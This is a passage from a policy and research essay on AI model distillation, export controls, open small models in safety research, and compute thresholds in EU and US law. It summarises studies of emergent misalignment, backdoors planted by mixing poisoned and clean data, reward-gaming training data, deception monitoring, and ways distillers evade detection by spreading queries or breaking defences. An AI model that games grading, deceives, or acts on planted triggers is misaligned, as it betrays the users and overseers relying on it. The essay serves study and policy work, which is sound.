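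In a joint advisory in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. According to the advisory, the companies sent their requests through cloud companies, services that pass questions on to many models, and resellers known as "transfer stations", and the Chinese government was probably aware. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

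Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the 12 include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025. Most of the others came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of R1 and V3, but not for the version of R1 used to train the six student models. For Moonshot AI, the agencies also list gpt-oss-20b, an open model whose licence allows people to train other models on its outputs. These problems make the list a poor record of which models were distilled from which, but they don't disprove the main accusation, which may rest on unpublished evidence.

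GPT-4 and GPT-4o existed before R1. DeepSeek has denied deliberately training on outputs from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by those models. If the agencies are right about R1, the six small models learned partly from closed American models, through R1. GPT-4 probably took more than 10^25 operations to train, by outside estimates. Some of the small models' ability could then have come from a model above the European threshold, even though R1 itself was well below it.

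In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents and other documents. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports the review's finding that distillation had spread from academic experiments into Chinese industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and made 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training text in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

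The university and Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Chinese officials had responded to the general accusation at a July meeting with US officials in Chengdu, where they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

The Shanghai researchers published their method. Their project shows why limits on query volume can't stop small-scale distillation. A customer who asks 5,000 difficult questions over a few weeks looks much like any other business customer, but someone who needs millions of answers has to spread the work over many accounts.

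### How much distillation helps followers

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures that would settle the matter.

CNAS reports that Epoch AI's limited measurements of publicly available distilled models showed meaningful gains on specific benchmarks. The experiments with models distilled from R1 and with small sets of examples are consistent with this. But one distilled model's gain on a mathematics test doesn't show how much of a country's progress comes from distillation.

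According to CNAS, directly measuring the effect of distillation would require researchers to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. They have neither the developer's base model nor its data, and the two runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't solve the problem. Chinese models are closer to American ones on science and coding tests than on abstract puzzles, but this would be expected whether their developers had distilled science and coding skills or had spent more of their own effort on useful skills.

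CNAS nevertheless considers the existing evidence strong enough to justify action. It argues, among other things, that capable companies in a very competitive market would not run such large campaigns unless they gained from them. This is good evidence that distillation is worth its price, but it doesn't show that a company would have fallen far behind without the outputs, because a company would also pay for outputs that saved it a few months on one skill.

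In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert argues that tricking a model into revealing its hidden reasoning, or disguising who is using it, should be called jailbreaking or abuse rather than distillation. He agrees that companies should not do these things and that stopping them matters, but says distillation is a standard method that academics and small companies also use. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models largely on outputs from Chinese open models, and Lambert's own institute used a mix of open and closed models for its Olmo family. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

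CNAS tries to avoid this problem by counting distillation as adversarial only if someone gains unauthorised access in order to build models for a foreign adversary or for organisations under that adversary's jurisdiction. This definition excludes most academic work, but it makes the label depend partly on the developer's country, even though a dangerous open student model would pose the same proliferation risk if an American company had made it.

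Lambert also worries that new rules would burden small developers or make it legally risky to use Chinese open models, while Chinese companies continued as before. His institute depends on the practices he defends, just as Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial interest in restricting them. His point about terminology is still sound, because a rule against training on another model's outputs would cover most of the field, including safety researchers. Banning fraudulent accounts would be much narrower, but it wouldn't affect a small developer that distils an open model such as Kimi K3 with permission.

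### Where tracking remains possible

A hosting site can refuse a dangerous model before many people have copied it, and it can require uploaders to declare a model's ancestors. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats mistakes by distributors, developers and governments as possible contributors to an attack. A site's control declines quickly after release. If Hugging Face deleted the 1.5-billion-parameter student today, the copies on ModelScope, the university cluster and private computers would remain. For the same reason, Zhang (2026) argues in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that developers of open models should state before release which kinds of attacker they have tested against, including the attackers' skills and resources.

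The House report proposes an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The list would help with companies that want to comply, but it would reveal less about the models a criminal runs on a laptop than about who supplies the models in a company's products, such as DoorDash's.

Cloud providers can see who is querying a model, from where and how often. They can also suspend customers who run a large open model for an attack. But when a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, for example, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share its contents with the model's developer. A distiller can split its queries among several providers so that each sees only some of them, and a transfer station can mix the distiller's queries with ordinary customers' requests.

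CNAS recommends that American companies share warning signs, such as suspicious accounts and hashes of prompts. It wants the government to confirm that this wouldn't break competition or privacy law. Sharing would mainly catch large distillation campaigns. It would do little to detect campaigns that use only a few thousand queries, and nothing to detect a small model that never uses cloud services.

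**Export controls.** A government can restrict chips or access to a teacher model, but it can't recover published weights. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time and so disabled both models worldwide. This cut off potential distillers along with all other users. Ten days before the order, CNAS had written that the department did not consider online access to a model a controlled item, and had recommended new legislation to close the gap.

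Chip controls limit how many large models a country can train and run, but they barely limit distillation, which takes very little computing power. CNAS still wants stronger chip controls because a developer needs computing power to turn distilled outputs into a leading model. That argument applies to Moonshot AI or Z.ai, but hardly to someone fine-tuning a model that Alibaba has already trained.

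Developers can try to make their models' outputs harder to learn from. The three agencies advise American companies to alter answers subtly when they suspect distillation, and several developers already replace a model's full reasoning with a summary. In antidistillation sampling, the teacher model uses a stand-in student to estimate which words would make its answers less useful for training, and favours those words. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes the method's usual trade-off as about a 40% loss of accuracy for the student in return for a 20% loss for the teacher. Paying customers would also notice the teacher's loss.

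Researchers had tested the defence only against a distiller who asked each question once and trained on the raw answers. Libon and colleagues tested it against a slightly more careful distiller, using a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 as the teacher and about 5,200 school mathematics problems. Ordinary clean-up of the collected answers, with no extra questions, restored a significant part of the student's accuracy. They conclude that a claim about such a defence means little unless it specifies how many questions the distiller can ask, how many different prompts the distiller has, and what the teacher's interface allows.

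This test covered only one defence and used small models, so it doesn't show that all such defences fail. Summaries remove steps that a student model would otherwise copy, and recovering those steps may be harder than undoing distorted wording. But defences on a closed model don't affect the open models that are only months behind it. A distiller who can download GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 can run it on private hardware and collect its complete answers and reasoning, without a provider counting the questions or changing the replies.

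## What small models have given safety research

Safety researchers benefit from the same properties that make a downloaded model hard to control. They can run it privately, retrain it as they like and keep using it after its developer withdraws it. They can also record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, and change them to see how its output changes, whereas customers of a closed model usually see only the text it produces. Other researchers can download the same model and check the results.

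Open weights give this access to a model of any size, but only small models make it cheap. Suppose a university group wants to fine-tune a 14-billion-parameter model fifty times, to compare ten datasets with five random seeds each. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, describe a typical run of this kind at a university in Lahore. It had 397 training steps of 16 examples, each up to 2,048 tokens long, or at most 13 million tokens. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the usual formula gives:

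6 × (14 × 10^9) × (1.3 × 10^7) ≈ 1.1 × 10^18 operations

At the speed assumed earlier, this takes about 45 minutes on one H100 chip. Fifty runs take 38 hours and cost about $115, assuming the chip rents for $3 an hour. Most examples are shorter than the limit, so training would probably cost less, but testing fifty models could easily cost more than training them.

Memory is a larger obstacle than computation with big models. A 14-billion-parameter model takes up 28 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a researcher can fine-tune it on one 80-gigabyte chip by training a small add-on such as LoRA. DeepSeek-R1 uses less than three times as much computation per token, but its parameters need nine such chips even at 8 bits each. The fifty runs also need little computation only because they start from a base model that someone else trained. If Alibaba trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5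 on the same 18 trillion tokens as the 32-billion-parameter version, that training used about 28,000 times as much computation as all fifty runs together.

### Which reasoning steps drive an answer

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the 14-billion-parameter R1 student to study which parts of a long reasoning trace matter. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences.

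They measured a sentence's importance by cutting the trace off just before it and having the model continue 100 times. They discarded continuations that began with a sentence similar in meaning to the original, then compared the remaining final answers with those the model reached when it kept the original sentence. A large difference meant the sentence had steered the model towards its answer. Doing this for every sentence in the 20 traces would take about 290,000 continuations, or roughly 600 million tokens. That would cost about $90 at the price DeepInfra charges for the larger student, which has 32 billion parameters.

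Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than those that carried out calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces it to answer immediately, had suggested the opposite. In one problem, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal in its thirteenth sentence, which led it to the correct answer, 19. The older method missed this sentence's influence because the model, when interrupted there, had not yet done the calculation.

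Bogdan and colleagues checked the result with two methods that require access to the model's internals. They examined attention heads, components that determine which earlier words affect the current one, and found that some concentrated on a few sentences, mostly those containing plans, doubts or checks of earlier work. They also blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how the later text changed. The results agreed with the first method in 19 of the 20 traces, though only weakly (an average correlation of 0.20).

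Someone monitoring a model's reasoning for signs of deception could use such methods to choose which sentences to examine most closely. The study doesn't show that this would work, because it covered ten mathematics problems and no deception. Bogdan and colleagues call it preliminary and note that a sentence's position in the trace also affects how much attention it gets.

### Small models made misaligned on purpose

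Biologists study diseases in fruit flies and mice, which they call model organisms. AI researchers use the same term for models in which they create a fault to study. One such fault is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad behavior makes it behave badly in general.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report discovering this effect in GPT-4o, a large closed model. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

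Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in open models that almost any laboratory can run, replacing the faulty code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. According to Betley and colleagues, these datasets produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and worked on models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. A very small LoRA adapter was enough to produce the effect, so researchers have far fewer changed parameters to examine.

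Other groups have used these datasets to look for the cause. Haseeb and Tahir trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one on each dataset, and ranked 368 attention heads by how strongly they pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Restoring a copy's top five heads to their original behaviour reduced misaligned answers from 51% to 13% in the copy trained on the financial dataset and from 39% to 23% in the medical one. Restoring random heads did much less. The test used only nine questions, so these percentages are rough.

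Earlier work had suggested that misaligned models share a single "direction", a pattern in their activations that researchers could remove to repair any of them. Li, Dai and colleagues at the University of Chicago tested this on models of up to 32 billion parameters in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). In one model, the directions from training on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical version made it more misaligned. These findings are compatible with those of Haseeb and Tahir, who used only the three advice datasets, which are similar in form. A developer who relied on the single-direction theory could have made a faulty model worse, a problem that outside researchers found using open models.

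Training a fault into a model can also damage it in ways that distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 published model organisms with 2 billion parameters, each with a hidden decision rule. The originals followed their rules, but their general chat scores averaged 86% of the base model's, and a classifier could easily recognise their written reasoning. In a second set of 19 models, a tool that translates internal activity into words revealed the planted habit more often in the models that had kept more of their general ability. A crudely trained model organism can therefore make a good tool look bad, and only someone able to retrain dozens of models would notice the problem.

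### Poison that needs clean data

Developers often screen training data one source at a time. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a set of examples can seem harmless when tested alone but, once mixed with clean data, create a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

The main experiment builds on subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's unrelated outputs. Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 number sequences for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on these answers, which contained only numbers, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary number sequences written for other users to the training data, and the resulting student answered in German 72% of the time when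 a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise. Longer training on the 5,000 poisoned examples alone did not have this effect.

They explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned data, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so the student can't tell which one goes with German. Training favours the task, which is the more prominent feature, and ordinary conversation doesn't involve that task. The clean data include the task without German, leaving the name as the better explanation. The model predicts the share of the teacher's trait that the student will show when it sees the trigger:

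L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give an L of 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to 76%. These figures are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the match doesn't confirm the theory because the constants are only illustrative.

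The effect also appeared without a teacher and with a harmful trait. One dataset contained examples of a model gaming its grading under an instruction to do so. After training on this data alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction. When clean examples made up 80% of the data, the rate was 15.7%.

A developer who distils several specialised teachers into one student could accidentally create such a mixture if one teacher had a hidden fault. That teacher's outputs would be the poison and the other teachers' outputs the clean data. Clarke and colleagues didn't test this. Apart from a tiny image classifier, they used only models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect in frontier models is unknown. Their experiments do show why it helps that small models are cheap to train, because each point on their graphs required training another model, usually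 three times.

### Automated researchers and larger models

Because small models take little compute to train, AI systems can also do some of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip and shared the score with the others. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that noticeably reduced general ability. At about 30 minutes each, the 1,601 methods would have taken about 800 chip-hours of training.

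The agents' best methods reduced all ten failures, including on tests the agents had never seen. For deception, they closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while proposals from six human researchers closed an average of 20%. This comparison favours the agents because they could try again after each failure, which the humans could not, and because it compares the agents' best work with the average human proposal. The best agent method was only 20% better than the best human one, according to Anthropic, which ran the project through its Fellows research programme.

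The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. This is the clearest case of a result from small models holding in larger ones, but the larger models were still fairly small. The largest starting model had 7 billion parameters, so the larger versions had at most about 33 billion, which can fit on a home graphics card when compressed.

An earlier project tried to transfer a method across a much larger gap in model size and failed. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, as a stand-in for the future problem of humans supervising AI systems smarter than they are. The strong model had 4 billion parameters and the weak one 0.5 billion. Human researchers had recovered 23% of the performance gap between the two, and Claude's best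 method recovered 97%. The Decoder reports that when Anthropic applied that method to its production model Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant.

Anthropic tested only one method on Sonnet 4, with a simple scoring system, so other methods might have worked. It also warns that automated researchers tend to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they are given. The later project guarded against this by using three to five benchmarks for each failure. Chen and colleagues found that optimising for just one benchmark did not produce methods that worked elsewhere. Their methods may have transferred because of the better testing or because the difference in model size was smaller.

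The research procedure may carry over to large models more easily than particular methods do. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 search for training data that would improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 worked directly on Opus 4.8, and only Anthropic could have given it that access.

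Some faults hardly appear in small models. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each one twice. Only two models, with 235 and 671 billion parameters, became misaligned both times. A researcher who had tried the original data on a few small models might have concluded that emergent misalignment didn't exist. Turner and colleagues' datasets do produce it in small models, but they came after Betley and colleagues had found the effect in a large one.

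Advice on preventing misalignment may depend on model size too. Betley and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model and concluded that stopping training early would probably not prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during training and found that stopping early worked. On average, the models had learned 93% of the intended task before misalignment appeared. The two groups also used different questions and definitions of misalignment, so size may not be the reason they disagree.

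### How capable the models need to be

Most of these experiments did not need the latest small models. Haseeb and Tahir's October 2026 paper used a Qwen model from 2024, and Clarke and colleagues' November 2026 paper used two models from spring 2025. Both studies could have gone ahead unchanged if companies had stopped releasing better small models in mid-2025.

None of the experiments needed a model that could help with a pathogen or write an exploit. A model trained on filtered data, like those in *Deep Ignorance*, would have worked equally well for most of them. Researchers testing ways to remove dangerous knowledge are an exception, because they need a model that has it.

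*Thought Anchors* needed a capable student, because a model that never solves a hard problem has no successful reasoning to examine. The January 2025 student was good enough, and researchers can keep using it. Larger models matter more for studying faults that grow with ability. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but about 50% in GPT-4.1. A better small student might show such faults more clearly, but Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that studying some of them requires a large model.

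New training methods may produce new faults, so research that relied entirely on old models would eventually become less useful. Researchers therefore gain something from each new release, but they gain much less from another capable student model than from small open models as a whole, most of which are already public and cannot be withdrawn.

### Research access without open release

Developers could let researchers study a model without publishing its weights. Casper and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses before deciding whether to publish the weights. Staged release would suit some experiments better than others.

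| Experiment | What the researchers needed | Could they do it without the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling sentences in a reasoning trace | The full trace, and a way to continue from any point in it | Yes, if the developer shows the trace |
| Measuring and blocking attention | Readings from inside the model, and a way to change them | Only on a system built for this |
| Discovering emergent misalignment | Fine-tuning and ordinary questions | Yes, as with GPT-4o |
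| Testing whether to stop training early | Copies saved during training | Only if the service provides them |
| Mixing poisoned and clean data | Many training runs, with control over the training algorithm | Partly |

Emergent misalignment is good evidence that controlled access can support safety research, since researchers discovered it in a closed model. But such access limited the follow-up work. Schreiber and Goldstein had no saved copies of GPT-4o from partway through training, so they couldn't look for the point at which misalignment began. They lowered the learning rate instead, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. In the poisoned-data study, the student model never learned to answer in German when trained with a simpler algorithm, so a service that didn't let researchers choose the algorithm might have hidden the effect.

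A developer could build a system that lets approved researchers run their own code on a model and read its activations, but not copy its weights. This would suit large models that are too dangerous to publish and too expensive for universities to run. But the research would depend on the developer, who could reject a critical project or retire the model before anyone had repeated the experiment. Governments could also interrupt access. The export order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide, would have stopped such research on them for everyone outside the company.

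Anthropic uses open-weight models for all its Fellows projects, even though it has much stronger models of its own. For the weak-to-strong experiment, it chose the two Qwen models partly because they were small enough to run tests quickly. This supports keeping harmless small models open. It doesn't justify opening a student model that can help with weapons, because approved researchers could study that model's dangerous abilities under supervision and use safer models for everything else.

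### Defenders and attackers

Defenders also use small open models for practical security work. A hospital can run one on its own computers to check messages or code without sending private data to another company. Small models are also cheap enough to run on every message or file. AISLE's scans similarly covered all of FreeBSD's core code for under $100, though with a closed model.

Companies now release open models for these purposes. The Next Web describes two from the same week. Mistral's Shieldstral is a small classifier that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, and Mistral says it matches models seven times its size. Cisco's Antares looks for vulnerabilities in code. An attacker can do little with a content filter except practise getting past it, but a model that finds flaws is equally useful to someone who wants to exploit them.

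Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. His company used the large open model GLM-5.2 while defending itself against a breach. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls the argument overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware group can.

Neither Papadatos nor Delangue offers measurements, but the Firefox experiment described earlier supports Papadatos on this point, since GLM-5.3 built its exploits before users had received the fixes. A better model can write a fix sooner, but a hospital may still have to test the fix on medical equipment and wait until it can safely restart the machines. Delangue's argument fits better where one organisation can protect everyone at once. Hugging Face can scan the files it hosts, and an e-mail provider can add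 a filter for all its customers overnight.

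## Legal analysis of whether thresholds can reach small distilled models

A distilled model's compute total could include the compute used to train its base model, fine-tune it, generate training data with the teacher, and train the teacher itself. For a distilled model like DeepSeek's, only training the base model and training the teacher take large amounts of compute. The laws mostly count the base model's training, but none clearly counts the teacher's, and European guidance expressly excludes it.

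### What European law counts

The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" training compute, which under Recital 111 includes pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2, 2026.

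Under the guidelines, a developer who builds on existing weights must count the compute used to produce them. Compute used to generate synthetic training data also counts, including for answers the developer discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. Compute used to train a teacher model does not count.

The synthetic data rule adds little to the compute total, as DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student shows. Alibaba used about 3.5 × 10^24 operations to train the base model. Generating the 4.3 billion tokens of training data with R1 took about 2 × (37 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9), or 3.2 × 10^20 operations. Even if DeepSeek had discarded 99 of every 100 answers R1 generated, counting them all would have raised the total by less than 1%.

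The guidelines also determine who is responsible for a modified model. Someone who modifies another company's model becomes its legal "provider" only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, and fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so a developer would have to fine-tune on more than about a third as many tokens as the original model was trained on. For Qwen2.5-32B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, that is about 6 trillion. DeepSeek fine-tuned it on at most 13 billion, counting repeats, which is less than 1/460 of that amount.

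DeepSeek released its students before the European duties began, but a company that followed the same procedure today would probably not count as the provider of its own students. Alibaba would have duties only for the base model. This is strange, because the fine-tuning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from about 17% to 73%. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could still decide that such a jump is a significant change. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that fine-tuning has quickly changed what open models can do with far less than a third of the original compute.

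A much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, indicates whether a model that generates language counts as "general-purpose". All six R1 students are probably above it. But the Act exempts providers of open models below the systemic-risk threshold from most of the basic duties. They mainly have to maintain a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and neither duty involves testing for dangerous abilities.

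A company that distils its own model may be in a different position. The European Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's "lifecycle", and mentions distillation as a technique that blurs where a model begins and ends. On a broad reading, a company that distilled its own regulated model would have the same duties for the student as for the teacher. On a narrow reading, a student with its own pre-training run is a separate model. The guidelines' exclusion of the teacher's training compute fits the narrow reading better.

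The Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study written for the Commission's research centre, relies on this power to deal with risky small models. But to qualify, a model must have capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't regard this standard as fixed, so it rises with the frontier. A small model a year behind could give dangerous help and still not qualify on capability. The Commission might designate it for its impact instead, but for an open model the evidence of impact would come after people had copied the weights.

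### What the American laws count

California and New York count the compute used for later fine-tuning together with that of the original training run, so anyone who fine-tuned an open model that took more than 10^26 operations to train would probably exceed the threshold too. If a student model were trained only on such a model's outputs, the original model's compute would not count toward the student's total.

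As signed in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act also applied to models made by "knowledge distillation" from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost over $5 million, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The act defined knowledge distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities. The March 2026 amendments removed this clause.

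The clause would have missed students like DeepSeek's even if their teacher had been trained with more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter student took at most about 1,700 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost around $5,000, or a thousandth of the clause's minimum. If a regulator had also counted the price of the teacher's answers, 4.3 billion tokens would have added about $516,000 at the $120 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for GPT-4 in early 2023. The total would still have been only about a tenth of the minimum.

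Cooley explains that the original act also applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. The clause would mainly have covered expensive distilled models from the largest companies, so removing it made little difference to the outsiders and small groups that are hardest to oversee.

### Hidden teachers and two proposed fixes

Pistillo and Villalobos describe three routes to a more capable model. The developer can train a larger model, cross the threshold and comply. It can reuse a model that is below the threshold, hoping to match a larger one without paying for the extra compute. Or it can train an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never put it on the market, and sell a student model that falls below the threshold.

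The second route is doubtful for distillation, because a student rarely becomes much better than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos's evidence for surpassing the teacher comes from related methods in reinforcement learning. One of these is "kickstarting", in which a student learns from trained agents but can improve on them. In one experiment, the student matched an agent trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps and ended up 42% better. This method is very different from fine-tuning a language model on another model's answers.

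The incognito route is realistic, since companies already keep their strongest models to themselves. The American laws partly cover it. New York's definition of a frontier developer, in the text published by the New York State Senate, includes anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it. Large developers must also send the state summaries, usually every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using such models internally. But the student isn't a frontier model, so its release doesn't require a public report, and the state could know about the teacher without learning anything about the student.

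In Europe, the duties apply when a company puts a model on the market. The European Commission counts internal use as putting it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others. Using a model to generate training data for a commercial student model could plausibly meet that test, though the guidelines don't give this example. Pistillo and Villalobos add that the incognito route's success depends on whether regulators verify reported compute and look for unreleased models.

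They propose two fixes. One would regulate every student of a teacher above the threshold. The other would lower the threshold about tenfold for distilled models, to 10^24 operations in Europe and 10^25 in the United States, to offset the compute that distillation saves. The table applies both to the R1 family. Its compute totals assume that Alibaba trained every size of Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, and leave out the extra mathematics training it gave the two smallest.

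| Student | Total compute (FLOP) | Regulate students of large teachers: R1 as teacher | Same fix, if the teacher were above 10^26 | Lower threshold, EU (10^24) | Lower threshold, US (10^25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | 1.7 × 10^23 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen, 7B | 8.2 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Llama, 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | Yes | Borderline | No |
| Qwen, 14B | 1.6 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
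| Qwen, 32B | 3.5 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama, 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | Yes | Yes | Borderline |

The borderline cases depend on how the developer estimates training compute. Erben and colleagues found that estimates based on chip use and estimates based on parameters differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, enough to move the 7- and 8-billion-parameter students across the threshold. For the 70-billion-parameter student, Meta's reported chip-hours give a total close to 10^25 floating-point operations.

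A rule that covers models distilled from teachers above a compute threshold would cover none of the six models distilled from R1, because R1 itself was below every threshold. If the teacher had been large enough, the rule would cover all six, including the smallest. Such a rule is therefore the better match for the danger lawmakers have in mind, provided a regulator can identify the teacher.

The lower European threshold would cover the three largest students. It would not cover R1, which is openly available and more capable than any of them, because R1 isn't counted as distilled. It would also miss the students that are easiest to run. The tenfold adjustment fits this case poorly too, since DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student took at least as much total compute as its teacher.

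The lower threshold would also burden small developers more than Pistillo and Villalobos suggest. They argue that the burden would be light because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10^24 by the end of 2024. But if the base model's compute counts, anyone who distils into a large enough open model would exceed the threshold, however little compute they use themselves. Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned s1 from Qwen2.5-32B in about seven chip-hours, yet it would be covered because of the compute Alibaba used to train the base model. If the base model's compute didn't count, the lower threshold would cover none of the R1 students. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that cheap distillation could increase the number of developers affected, and mention Orca, a student of OpenAI's models made by a team of six.

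Erben and colleagues would instead raise Europe's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. They think the current threshold covers too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk, and they want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The disagreement is about what a threshold is for. A threshold meant to give early warning of new abilities excludes small student models by design and can rise with the frontier, but one meant to cover every model with a given ability has to keep falling as training becomes more efficient.

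### Proving who taught whom

A rule that depends on the teacher needs evidence of which model the teacher was. Erben and colleagues point out that it is difficult to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model generated it. One widely used training set, UltraFeedback, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed, whose developers haven't disclosed how much compute they used.

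If the OpenAI answers in V3's web data made V3 a student of GPT-4, which was probably above 10^25 FLOP, then R1 and its six students would be descendants of GPT-4, and Europe would regulate all of them. It would also regulate almost any model trained on recent web pages. A workable rule would have to cover only deliberate collection of a model's answers, or only training data with more than some minimum number of them. That minimum would have to be very low, since 1,000 examples can be enough for distillation.

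The teacher model's owner has the best records of deliberate collection, but is usually a competitor of the company under suspicion. If the distiller runs an open teacher model privately, there may be no outside records. The errors in the US agencies' list of distilled models, described earlier, suggest that even governments with access to intelligence have trouble establishing which models were distilled from which.

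Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Distilled students would often stand out, but so would models with better data or heavy tuning for the benchmarks. A regulator could therefore use the method to choose which models to investigate, but not to prove that a company had distilled a particular model.

Even with a known teacher, it isn't obvious how much of its compute to assign to the student. Erben and colleagues concluded that nobody can reliably convert an improvement in a student's ability into a share of the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos's first fix avoids this problem by treating the teacher's status as a yes-or-no question, but it therefore treats a student that learned from 1,000 answers the same as one that learned from a billion.

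### Whether thresholds push developers towards small models

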